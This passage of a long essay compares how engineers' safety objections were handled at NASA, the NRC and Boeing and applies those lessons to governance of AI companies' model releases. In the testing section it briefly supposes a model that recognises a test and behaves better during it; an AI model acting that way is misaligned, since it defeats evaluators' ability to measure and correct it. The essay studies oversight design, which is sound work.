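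Boisjoly's best evidence came from a flight in January 1985, the coldest so far, when Thiokol calculated that the O-rings had been at 53°F. Gas had got past the primary seals in both boosters and left jet-black grease along arcs of 80 and 110 degrees. *Telecon Meeting*, Boisjoly's own account, traces his alarm to having inspected this hardware himself. Somebody objected that a flight at 75°F had also shown soot. Boisjoly answered that the cold flight had shown much more, but he couldn't quantify his concern when NASA asked him to. He had been trying since October to get data on how the rubber behaved. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, ended the presentation by recommending against any launch below 53°F.

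The engineers could have made a stronger argument than the one on their charts. Investigators later compared all the earlier flights, including those without damage, and found heat damage to the O-rings on four of the 21 launches at 61°F or warmer and on every colder launch. Nobody at Thiokol or NASA had made that comparison, which would have given sceptical managers evidence they could check rather than an impression.

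George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against Thiokol's advice. Mulloy objected that NASA had no launch rule for joint temperature and that Thiokol was inventing one on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights. He remembered saying that NASA might then be unable to launch until April. Thiokol asked to leave the call for five minutes and stayed off for thirty.

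During the break Jerry Mason, the senior Thiokol executive present, said they needed to make a management decision. Arnold Thompson, another engineer, sketched the joint again and Boisjoly showed his photographs, but both stopped when they saw that nobody was listening. Managers took some reassurance from tests in which an O-ring had sealed with an eighth of an inch cut out of it. Mason asked Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Four executives then decided without polling the engineers, and at about 11 p.m. Thiokol recommended launch. When Reinartz asked whether anyone on the line disagreed, nobody spoke.

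For part of that evening, Thiokol could have stopped the launch by repeating its advice. But the veto belonged to the company, so the engineers could no longer block the launch once their managers decided to support it.

### The reversed burden of proof

Lund told the commission that Thiokol had always had to show NASA that it was ready to fly, and that the roles had switched that night: "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready." Neither he nor anyone else could prove that the motor would fail. Most joints had held on earlier flights, including the cold one.

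The switch mattered so much because the less anyone knows about the risk, the more the decision depends on which rule applies. Suppose the evidence is compatible with any chance of failure between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10. The shuttle stays on the ground if engineers must show that the risk is below 1 in 1,000 before it can launch, but it flies if they must show that the risk is above 1 in 10 to delay it.

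The managers were not simply indifferent to safety. Mulloy could cite two tests in which an O-ring had sealed at 30°F, though these used a test device rather than a real joint, and the forecast was for even colder weather. Boisjoly accepted that managers had the right to hear engineers and then decide. The managers' handling of the information afterwards is harder to defend. At 11:30 p.m., Mulloy spoke to Arnold Aldrich, the Level II manager, about the ships that recovered the boosters, but did not mention the O-rings. At 5 a.m., he and Reinartz told Marshall's director, William Lucas, that Thiokol's concern had been resolved. Lucas testified that he would have objected had he known that nearly all of Thiokol's engineers opposed the flight. He was speaking in hindsight, after seven people had died, but the commission also thought it highly unlikely that fully informed officials would have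 launched.

### An authority outside the programme

On 1 February 2003 NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, and its crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam had struck the wing during launch. Engineers asked for photographs of the wing in orbit, but managers refused. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found that engineers had again been expected to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, because they needed evidence of damage to get the photographs that might have provided that evidence.

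The board concluded that the shuttle programme should not judge its own exceptions to technical rules. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," board member Stephen Turcotte said in an article by the journalist Graham Warwick. The board proposed an independent technical authority. According to the text published by Spaceflight Now, this body would set technical standards, hold the sole power to waive them, decide what counted as an anomaly and independently verify launch readiness. Mulloy could not have waived his own launch constraint under such a system. NASA headquarters would fund the authority directly, so that it did not depend on the programme it might delay.

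NASA built a looser version, described in its governance handbook (NASA, 2020). It divides technical authority among engineering, safety, and health officials, whose funding is separate from the programmes they oversee. They rule on requests to waive technical requirements, but the programme manager remains responsible for safety. Their authority comes from NASA's administrator, who can overrule them. In June 2006 the chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and the head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, opposed launching the shuttle Discovery because foam might break off its fuel tank. Their objections reached the administrator, Michael Griffin, as Boisjoly's never had, but Griffin decided to fly. Neither man appealed, because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery returned safely in July.

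The structure changed again in May 2026, when NASA (2026) made its associate administrator chief engineer as well. Engineering authority had run from the associate administrator to the chief engineer, so with one person in both posts, a dissenting engineer has one fewer independent senior official they could try to persuade. But the directorates that run missions now report directly to the administrator, which separates the chief engineer somewhat from their schedules.

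### Filing a formal dissent at NASA

A NASA engineer who disagrees with a decision can agree after all, support the decision despite disagreeing, or raise a Formal Dissent. A Formal Dissent is for a substantive disagreement that the engineer thinks is important enough for higher management to review. NASA's older training slides, *Dissenting Opinion Process*, exclude milder reactions, such as preferring another option or being able to live with the decision.

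A dissenter has to ask explicitly for the formal process. She and the people she disagrees with then write down the facts they agree on and their separate positions, reasons and recommendations, and present these together to the next level of management. If the answer doesn't satisfy her, she can appeal level by level to the administrator, and the director of her centre can ask for a faster hearing. An official who rejects her dissent while an appeal is pending must explain why to her and to the managers above.

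NASA's dissent process would have fixed several problems with how objections were handled in January 1986. Reinartz could not have kept the objection at Level III, and Lucas would have read the engineers' reasons instead of hearing that the matter was settled. But NASA requires a dissent to have "a clear and sound rationale", and managers could have used that phrase against an engineer who had photographs but no numbers. The process also doesn't automatically halt a launch, so an engineer who objects the night before depends on somebody agreeing to wait. The handbook binds contractors only as far as their contracts specify, and Boisjoly worked for a contractor, Thiokol.

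Whether dissents change decisions is disputed. NASA claims in its training slides that there are numerous examples of dissents that led to safety improvements. *Stifling Dissent*, a comparison of federal dissent channels by the watchdog Project On Government Oversight, found few public success stories across government. Both may be right, since an agency has little reason to publicise a quiet correction. However, outsiders can't check NASA's claim.

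### Starliner

The first crewed test flight of Boeing's Starliner capsule shows how much the rules depend on managers' behaviour. In June 2024 the capsule carried the astronauts Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams to the space station. Five thrusters failed on the approach, and for a time Starliner could not move towards the station. After weeks of argument, NASA sent it back empty and brought the astronauts home on a SpaceX capsule in March 2025.

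The Space Review's *We failed them* summarises an independent report, based on 66 interviews, that NASA released in February 2026. Some staff felt that NASA had to show the capsule was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show it was safe. The burden of proof had been reversed in the same way in 1986 and 2003. Interviewees described shouting in meetings and optimistic presentations that seemed like lobbying, and one compared arguing the other side to "pushing a rock uphill". For 41 of the 60 months before the flight, a planned launch date was no more than six months away. Jared Isaacman, NASA's administrator, wrote to staff that more than thirty scheduled launch attempts had produced schedule pressure and "decision fatigue". In *Message from Jared Isaacman* (2026), he also said that NASA failed to declare a mishap because of concern for the programme's reputation.

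NASA nevertheless settled the argument over the return in favour of caution and brought Starliner back empty. The capsule lost another thruster on the way down, which left no backup for one axis of control. NASA had settled the argument over the launch the other way, accepting a known thruster risk without resolving its cause. Its choice probably changed because by August 2024 the thrusters had already failed in flight and another company's capsule could bring the crew home, which made caution easy to justify. A week after the report's release, NASA replaced the heads of space operations and of the commercial crew programme. SpacePolicyOnline's *Two Top NASA Spaceflight Leaders Replaced* notes that Isaacman did not connect the changes with Starliner.

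### Differing opinions at the nuclear regulator

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects civilian reactors, gives its staff two main ways to object in writing. An employee can use "non-concurrence" to attach her objection to a document awaiting approval, and managers have to respond. Once the agency has taken a position, employees and contractors can file a differing professional opinion.

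At the NRC, a panel of three people who were not involved in the decision reviews the dissenting opinion. The employee who filed it proposes one of them. The panel reports to the head of the relevant office or region, who decides. The employee can then appeal to the NRC's executive director for operations, or to the commission's leadership if her office reports directly to it. She can also ask the agency to publish the file. At NASA, a dissent goes up the same management chain that made the decision, whereas at the NRC people with less at stake examine it first.

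Michael Peck, formerly the NRC's senior resident inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, used the procedure in 2013. Geologists had found a new fault close to the plant. Peck argued that an earthquake on it could shake the reactors harder than their licence allowed for, and that the plant should shut down until its owner showed that the equipment would survive. The panel and then the head of the reactor office disagreed with him, and he lost his appeal in September 2014. The plant kept running throughout. Peck got an independent technical review, written reasons and a public record, but the decision did not change.

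Reactor operators have a much stronger rule. Each licence sets limiting conditions for operation, such as the minimum number of working pumps. When a plant no longer meets one, federal regulations require the operator to shut the reactor down or take the remedial steps that the licence permits. An engineer who finds a broken pump doesn't have to judge the likelihood of a meltdown or persuade anyone of it, because regulators considered that risk when they wrote the licence, before anyone knew what a shutdown would cost on a particular day.

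### Boeing's engineers as their own inspectors

Civil aviation also has numerical limits, but Boeing misapplied them on the 737 MAX. Two of the airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down after a false reading from a single sensor.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets Boeing employees do much of the certification of Boeing aircraft on its behalf. These "authorized representatives" owe a duty to the FAA but are paid by Boeing. The *Final Committee Report* on the 737 MAX by the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020) cites a 2016 internal survey in which 39 per cent of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey did not measure how often pressure changed a technical finding, but the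 worry about reporting suggests that formal complaints would undercount cases of pressure.

The committee also described a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and judged the result catastrophic. The design relied on a response within about four seconds. At least four authorized representatives knew of the test but did not tell the FAA.

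Their silence mattered because the permitted failure rate depends on how severe a failure would be. FAA guidance allows a catastrophic failure about once in a billion flight hours, and a "major" one about once in 100,000. A fleet of 5,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would accumulate 15 million hours annually. It could expect one failure in about 67 years at the catastrophic limit, and 150 a year at the major limit. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (National Transportation Safety Board, 2019) reports that Boeing had classed unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as major, on the assumption that pilots would recognise and correct it. The mistake was in this classification rather than in the failure limits, which everybody had agreed on.

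In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a manager at Boeing's 737 factory near Seattle, urged the head of the programme to halt the production line because exhausted workers were making mistakes. Boeing kept the line running. Pierson testified to Congress in December 2019 that when he said the military would stop for less, the executive replied that the military was not a profit-making organisation. The main inquiries blamed MCAS rather than factory errors for the crashes, so Pierson's warning did not predict them, but his case shows that a request to stop work can achieve little when nobody is obliged to grant it.

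In December 2020, Congress passed a law that barred manufacturers from interfering with these representatives. Boeing moved them under separate management. In February 2024, an expert panel created by the law reported that this change had reduced the opportunities for interference. The panel still saw room for retaliation, particularly through pay and the ranking of staff for furloughs.

### Why employees keep quiet

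Even a good procedure for raising concerns works only if someone chooses to use it. Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 employees in industries such as consulting, finance and pharmaceuticals. Of these, 85 per cent remembered at least one occasion when they had felt unable to raise an important concern with a superior. Their most common fear was being seen as troublemakers or complainers, and many also thought that speaking up would achieve nothing. The small sample is weak evidence of how often people stay silent, but it suggests that rules against dismissal address only part of the fear.

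*Implicit Voice Theories* (Detert and Edmondson, 2011) examines beliefs that keep people silent even under a supportive manager, including the beliefs that one needs solid data before speaking and that one shouldn't go over a superior's head. Rodney Rocha, a NASA engineer who wanted photographs of Columbia's wing, drafted an email warning of grave hazards but never sent it because he did not want to jump the chain of command.

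Aghion and Tirole's warning about self-censorship applies to error reports too. Amy Edmondson compared nursing units in the 1990s and found that the better-led ones recorded more medication errors, apparently because nurses there felt safer reporting them.

A further difficulty is that software engineers often object to what a product is for. Widder, Zhen, Dabbish and colleagues (2023), in *It's about power*, surveyed 115 software engineers and interviewed 21 across five continents. Participants named their own ethical concerns, which ranged from bugs to military work, surveillance and the existence of a whole industry. They had raised concerns with managers, refused tasks or considered leaving, but many felt unable to resolve their concerns. Company incentives limited what they could achieve, as did personal insecurity, such as depending on the job for income or a visa. The participants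 were volunteers, who may care about ethics more than most engineers do. Still, they had already noticed ethical problems, which weakens the idea that companies mainly need to train staff to notice them.

### What AI companies could copy

AI companies could adopt several of these arrangements without scientific advances. Boeing is the closest precedent because AI developers also test their own products, though their testers owe no legal duty to a regulator. A company could fund its evaluators separately from its product teams, keep managers with launch targets from influencing evaluators' pay, and let only the evaluators grant exceptions to test requirements. It could also let employees propose a reviewer, as the NRC does.

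| | NASA formal dissent | NRC differing professional opinion | OpenAI report of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounds | Serious disagreement with a decision | Disagreement with an established position | Breach or poor application of the safety framework |
| First review | Next level of management | Panel of three, one proposed by the filer | Company investigation |
| Appeal | Up to the administrator | Executive director or commission leadership | None in the framework |
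| Automatic halt | No | No | No |

The reactor licence is much harder to imitate because AI developers have no agreed failure criteria. Thiokol's engineers could say that no O-ring had flown below 53°F. A general-purpose model has no single measure like temperature that shows where past experience ends, and users keep finding new uses for it. Each version also behaves differently from the last, so a good record for one is weak evidence about the next.

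Testing alone can't easily fill the gap. If a model has a probability p of failing in each independent trial, it passes n trials in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, so after 30,000 trials without a failure, a tester can be 95 per cent confident only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 10,000. At that rate, a model that handles a million tasks a day could fail 100 times a day. The bound also holds only if the trials resemble real use, and they don't if the model recognises a test and behaves better during it.

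Like Boisjoly, an AI researcher who objects to a launch will therefore often have a few disturbing observations but no failure rate. A strict duty to prove safety would protect her, but it might block every frontier model, and executives would soon look for ways around it. The Columbia board's proposal that people outside the programme decide what counts as an anomaly is more practical. A company could give its evaluators that power and delay a launch until someone had explained each anomaly to their satisfaction, even if they could not show that the model was dangerous.

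## Boards, trusts and scientists as directors

The Columbia accident board wanted people outside the shuttle programme to judge its exceptions. In an AI company, the board of directors comes closest to that role because it can overrule or replace the chief executive. Some scientists have joined such boards from universities or research institutes, while others founded their companies and kept enough votes to choose directors. A scientist on a board doesn't need to persuade an executive, but she may know much less about a model than the staff who built it.

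### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, controls the company that builds and sells OpenAI's models. The company is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit firm with a stated public purpose. The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.

The Foundation's board has a Safety and Security Committee. When OpenAI (2024) announced the committee in May of that year, Altman was one of the four directors leading it, and it could only make recommendations to the full board. In September OpenAI made it an independent oversight body without Altman. Its new chair, Zico Kolter, runs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University and, according to OpenAI, works mainly on AI safety and the robustness of models. The Decoder lists the other members as the chief executive of Quora, a retired general and a former general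 counsel of Sony, so Kolter was the only scientist.

The committee already had its main powers when OpenAI restructured in October 2025. OpenAI agreed in writing to preserve them in return for the attorneys general of California and Delaware not objecting to the restructuring. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the committee can require safeguards, "up to and including halting the release of models", even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) records the same power. The committee therefore has a broader scope than the staff have under the Preparedness Framework, whose thresholds cover only a few dangerous capabilities. In an Associated Press interview published by Fortune (2025), Kolter said the committee considers the whole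 range of safety problems, which could include a chatbot that harms users' mental health.

The California agreement also promises the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. A right to approve is stronger than a right to halt, because an undecided committee can hold up a launch without having to act in time to halt it. OpenAI has not published the contract that creates the approval right, so outsiders cannot tell how the right works or which decisions count as safety decisions. The published terms give these powers to the committee as a body, so Kolter presumably has to persuade his colleagues to use them.

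The committee has broad rights to information. Kolter may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees, and he receives everything its directors receive, including any further safety information. The Foundation can request free access to models and employees, and its board settles any disagreement with the company over what the Foundation reasonably needs. But the committee's members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of the restructuring, found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the committee has formal authority but little time to investigate, which leaves much of the real authority with the company staff who write its briefings.

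The July break-in at Hugging Face shows that a serious incident could happen before the committee had a release to consider. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders had linked suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". The public does not know whether anyone told the committee. OpenAI later gave the committee oversight of the investigation.

The committee's independence also depends on who sits on the Foundation's board. By Not For Private Gain's count, nine of the Foundation's ten directors also sat on the company's board, and six of the ten had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. The attorneys general had required a second director, besides Kolter, to serve only the Foundation by late October 2026. OpenAI seems to have met this condition in September, when the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the committee. He attends the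 company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, working on how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4 per cent over the next year and 15 per cent over three years, and stressed that the numbers were subjective. Publishing this would make it awkward for him to approve a dangerous model quietly. But one commenter on the LessWrong version, *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, argued that AI companies had already captured much of the AI safety community, and read the appointment as a commitment not to discuss those companies honestly. Christiano's votes would be the best evidence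 of which view is right, but the committee doesn't publish them.

### The delays that Kolter described

When OpenAI restructured, experts disagreed about whether the Foundation would use its powers. Robert Bartlett, a law professor at Stanford, told KPBS (2025) that the agreement envisaged a "pretty active role" for the committee. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business.

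Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman in May 2026. According to the transcript that Not For Private Gain quotes, he said the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models". He said it had also caused delays on many other occasions by asking for information or more data before its final review, and that the company had not pushed back.

This is the clearest documented case of such a body delaying a frontier model. A request for a delay implies an earlier planned date, so the testimony comes close to showing what executives intended before the committee intervened. The committee's requests for data may be just as important. The launch waited until the company had answered them, so the committee, unlike Thiokol's engineers, did not have to prove that launching was unsafe.

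The evidence is limited because it comes from the committee's own chair, though under oath, and because the public does not know which models he meant, how long they were delayed or what worried the committee. The lack of resistance could mean that executives accept the committee's authority, or that the committee asks only for delays that cause them little trouble. It is also unclear whether the committee has had a part in any later decision. When OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quoted the head of safety systems and did not mention the committee.

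### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic gave an outside body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, power over its board but no direct power over its models. The Trust is meant to have five trustees with expertise in areas such as AI safety, national security and public policy. They hold a single Class T share, which pays them nothing and which they cannot sell. Under the rules Anthropic described in 2023, trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. The company must also notify them before taking steps that could significantly alter its business.

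The Trust can elect and remove a majority of Anthropic's board, but its control over one of those directors is limited. According to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, the trustees elect three of the seven directors and other shareholders elect three more. The Trust nominates the seventh, but nobody can appoint or remove that director without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control. If the seventh director sided with the three elected by other shareholders in a dispute over a launch, the Trust's directors would lose four to three, and the Trust could not replace the seventh director without the committee's consent.

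The trustees also cannot dismiss the chief executive themselves, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. They would need four directors willing to do it. To stop a release, they would have to persuade the board to overrule its executives, or appoint directors who would, and the model could easily be out by then. There appears to be no public account of the Trust delaying a model.

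Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports an offer price of $83 and says the company raised about $117 billion after costs, including money from a private sale at the same time. New investors gained little control. The Trust kept its share under the structure in the prospectus, and a separate share gives the seven co-founders 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters, so public investors cannot outvote them.

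The founders are a bigger constraint on the Trust than the public investors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees to overrule the Trust if they act together. Employees other than the founders have their own class of share, with votes on limited matters. If he is right, ordinary researchers have a small role in governing the company, because the founders would need employees' support to override the trustees. Mowshowitz also expects the Trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left. But he thinks it looks like a body for good corporate governance, not for AI safety. If so, its growing power may not bring more scientific judgement to the board.

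### DeepMind's bid for independence

Google bought DeepMind, a London laboratory, in 2014. In May 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that DeepMind's leaders had spent years trying and failing to negotiate a more independent legal structure. One idea was a form of company that nonprofit groups use. The founders reasoned that a single corporation should not control AI as powerful as they hoped to build. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder who led the laboratory, told staff that the talks were over and that a board of mostly senior Google executives would review the ethics of DeepMind's work.

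DeepMind's founders had already sold the company, so Google had no need to agree. DeepMind also depended on its owner's money and computers, and had lost £477 million in 2019. In 2023 Google merged it with another of its AI teams, which tied it more closely to the parent company. Anthropic's founders wrote their protections before they sold shares to the public, when investors could only accept the terms or decline to invest. When OpenAI needed the cooperation of the attorneys general, they obtained written commitments from the company to preserve the committee's existing powers.

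| | OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Google's review board for DeepMind, as reported in 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints its members | The Foundation's board | The existing trustees | Google |
| Who can remove or overrule it | The Foundation's board, which must tell California's attorney general before any material change to its powers | The founders and employees together, on Mowshowitz's reading | Google |
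| What information it gets | For its chair, everything the company's directors receive | Notice of major changes; outside review of Risk Reports on request | Not public |
| Can it stop a release? | Yes | Only through the directors it elects | Not public |

### Scientists who own the company

Scientist-founders can influence decisions without a committee because they hold executive power themselves. Several of Anthropic's seven co-founders, including its chief executive, Dario Amodei, became known for their research. Each continuing founder has one vote on how to use their joint 50.1 per cent of the voting power, so any four of the seven can decide most questions that go to shareholders. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* describes a filing in which the company calls the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission".

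Anthropic's founders also have a lot of money at stake. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists between 241 million and 245 million shares for each founder, including some options. At the offer price, each holding was worth about $20 billion. If withholding a model cut the share price by a tenth, each founder would lose about $2 billion on paper. The founders have pledged to give 80 per cent of their wealth to charity, which would reduce the personal loss to about $400 million. However, a founder who wants to do good with the other $1.6 billion has another reason to protect the share price.

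Anthropic's spending commitments add to the pressure to release models. Mowshowitz puts its obligations to pay for computing power at roughly $800 billion and its cash before the listing at $131 billion. The share sale raises that cash to about $248 billion, less than a third of the obligations. Future revenue has to cover most of the rest, and that revenue depends on releasing competitive models. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic also told investors that it would lose to its rivals unless it managed to speed up its AI research with AI. It would accept outside evaluators even if its rivals did not, but would slow development only if the rest of the industry did too.

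The founders may still care about safety. As directors of a public benefit corporation, they must balance shareholders' financial interests against the public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Anthropic warned investors that this might lead it to delay or abandon profitable opportunities. The law lets a founder choose caution but does not require it. OpenAI's rule is stricter, because its directors may not consider shareholders' financial interests when they decide questions of safety and security. That rule is hard to enforce because a director can nearly always find a safety argument for the profitable decision.

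A researcher who becomes chief executive keeps her knowledge but gains new reasons to launch. Her scientific background does not give staff researchers any influence when they disagree with her. It may even weaken their real authority, because she can check their technical work herself.

### Should the people who understand a model decide its release?

The argument for giving researchers the final say is that they know things about a model that executives miss. A tester may have watched a model for weeks and learned to distrust it without being able to quantify the danger. Her report leaves out some of what she learned, and the summary a busy executive reads leaves out more. If good decisions depend on understanding how a model fails, it seems sensible to leave them to the people who understand it best.

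That argument works for estimating a risk but not for deciding whether to accept it. Two people could both believe Christiano's figure of 4 per cent and still disagree about whether anyone may impose that risk on the public in exchange for better software or medicine, and training in machine learning does not settle the question. The philosopher David Estlund, in *Democratic Authority* (2008), calls it a fallacy to infer from someone's expertise that she has a right to rule. Nobody elected AI researchers, and the people who would suffer from their mistakes cannot remove them.

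Researchers may also profit from a release. Suppose a launch would earn a company $200 million but carries a 1 per cent chance of an accident costing $50 billion. The expected damage is $500 million, but if the company would have to pay only a tenth of the damage, its own expected cost is $50 million and it expects to profit from the launch. A scientist with shares in the company could know the exact risk and still launch, because her knowledge improves the decision only if she counts other people's losses.

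Attachment to the work is harder to measure and can bias people either way. Someone who has spent two years building a model wants to see it used and may explain away a bad test. A researcher who has built a career on warning about AI may find it hard to accept that a particular model is safe. The choice of scientist therefore affects the safety judgment, and boards and executives currently make that choice.

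These objections all apply to executives too. The public did not elect Altman or Amodei either, executives often own more of the company than its researchers do, and they have staked their reputations on its products. The objections are therefore a poor reason to prefer executives to scientists. They do count against letting any insider decide alone, but they would allow a compromise in which executives and scientists must both approve a launch.

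Suppose a model can be released only if both executives and scientists approve it. If executives would wrongly approve 20 per cent of dangerous models and scientists 10 per cent, and their mistakes are independent, only 0.2 × 0.1 = 2 per cent of dangerous models would get past both. If each group also wrongly refuses 10 per cent of safe models, 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19 per cent of safe models would be blocked. Those extra refusals are worth accepting if an accident would be catastrophic, but not if the likely harm is minor. The protection shrinks if both groups own shares in the company or rely on the same misleading test, because they will then tend to make the same mistakes. A veto for scientists therefore works best when someone other than the company pays them and they can run their own tests.

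### The case for a public decision

Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, agreed with OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra but argued that no private company should make that decision. Some users responded to the decision by promising to switch to Anthropic, and competitors could take advantage of any delay. He wanted governments to assess models and decide whether they were safe enough to release. A government can claim a public mandate, and it can bind every company at once, so a careful company need not fear losing customers to a careless one. By contrast, David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former Trump administration adviser, has said that AI companies should manage any safety risks themselves, according to CBS News.

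The American government already makes some of these decisions. In June 2026, the Trump administration used an emergency export control directive to force Anthropic to take its Mythos model and a companion model offline (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Later that month it asked to vet the customers for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 one by one, though it was unclear what the vetting involved. In August, however, OpenAI itself decided to slow work on Astra, and a White House official told Axios that the company had informed the administration voluntarily (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). There was no settled rule for when a company needed the government's permission.

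A mandate also doesn't guarantee that officials will use it for safety. The administration justified the order against Anthropic by citing national security, a concern narrower than harm to the public. President Trump has called fears that AI could endanger humanity a "hoax". A government that relies on a company's own tests also depends on the company's staff as much as a part-time director does.

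A more workable arrangement would have elected officials decide how much risk the public should accept and independent scientists judge whether a model met that limit. Reactor licences similarly separate choosing a limit from finding that a plant has broken it. Scientists would have a veto without having to decide what the public should tolerate. Officials would have to state a testable limit, which is much harder for a general-purpose model than for a reactor.

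It would also require enough qualified scientists outside the companies. Christiano, the second scientist to join OpenAI's committee, is also a senior adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that evaluates frontier models. To avoid a conflict of interest, he will now stay out of all the center's model evaluations and its work on OpenAI, which deprives the government of an experienced evaluator.

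## Scarce skills, threats to leave and resignations

Researchers who are hard to replace can influence a company without a seat on its board. Few people know how to train frontier models, and rivals compete to hire them. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that this competition pushed some pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025. An OpenAI investor told Curi that AI chief executives must prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep their best researchers. If the investor is right, a company that ignores staff with no formal say over a decision risks losing them.

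### When a threat to leave works

Suppose a group of researchers threatens to quit unless the company changes a decision. A company that cares only about its expected losses will concede when

p × L > C,

where p is the chance that the researchers carry out the threat, L is the company's loss if they go, and C is the cost of conceding.

In an invented example, researchers threaten to resign unless the company delays a launch. The delay would cost $1 billion, and losing the researchers would cost $20 billion. If executives see a 10 per cent chance that the researchers would leave, the expected loss from refusing is 0.1 × $20 billion = $2 billion, and the company should therefore agree to the delay. The same is true at any chance above 5 per cent, so executives can give in even when they think the threat is almost certainly a bluff.

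If AI systems took over much of the group's work, losing the researchers would cost only $5 billion. The expected loss would fall to $500 million, and the company should refuse. The researchers would be as skilled and sincere as before, but they would have to convince executives that the chance of their leaving was above 20 per cent. AI companies are working towards this kind of automation for commercial reasons. On Mowshowitz's reading of its filing, Anthropic told investors that it would lose to rivals unless AI sped up its research.

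Automation may at first increase some researchers' leverage. A senior researcher who directs hundreds of AI agents leaves more work idle when she quits than one who directs five colleagues. Her junior colleagues, whose tasks the agents have taken over, lose their leverage much sooner.

The condition also shows why researchers seldom win much alone. If a star researcher's departure would cost the company $200 million and there is an even chance that she will leave, the company should spend up to $100 million to keep her. That could cover a larger team for her or a change in a public statement, but not a delay costing $1 billion. To win the delay, she needs colleagues who will leave with her, whether they organise through a union or agree privately.

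The researchers most likely to object can be the ones whose departure would hurt the company least. Without the people who train a model, the company may have no product, but losing the safety researchers who test it may even bring the launch forward. Their departure matters more if the company's leaders value safety work for its own sake or fear the publicity.

The case for conceding also depends on how much it reduces the chance that people leave. If the delay would reduce that chance only from 10 to 6 per cent, the expected saving would be 0.04 × $20 billion = $800 million, which is less than the delay would cost. An executive who gives in once may also expect more demands and count them as part of the cost of conceding.

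### OpenAI's staff revolt of November 2023

OpenAI's employees showed how strong a threat to leave can be. On Friday 17 November 2023, the board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, explaining only that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications". Four of the six directors made the decision. One of them was Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the company's chief scientist, whose board seat gave him the formal authority to help start the crisis. He testified in Musk's lawsuit that he had spent months gathering evidence about Altman (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *There was a 'morale boost' when Elon Musk left OpenAI*).

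The directors made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. Greg Brockman, the president, resigned that day, as did Jakub Pachocki and two other senior researchers. Executives and investors spent the weekend trying to negotiate Altman's return. On Sunday night the directors instead replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the video site Twitch. Within hours Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI group there.

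On Monday, staff sent the directors a letter demanding that they resign and reinstate Altman. The signatories warned that they "may choose to resign" and join Microsoft's new subsidiary, according to InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter*. Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023) reported about 500 signatures at first and more than 700 by the afternoon. By the end of the day, 747 of 770 employees (97 per cent) had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Sutskever, who was still on the board, also signed and said he deeply regretted his part in its actions.

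Microsoft made the threat much easier to believe. According to the letter, as quoted in SBS's *OpenAI is in crisis*, the company had assured staff that it had jobs for all of them. Its chief technology officer then publicly promised to match their pay. Employees who threaten to quit usually have to look for new jobs and split up their teams, but OpenAI's staff could expect to keep working together at the company that already supplied their computing power.

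The employees who signed the letter also had money at stake. OpenAI had been arranging for investors led by the venture capital firm Thrive Capital to buy shares from employees at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion, roughly three times its value early that year. Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt, and investors completed it after he returned.

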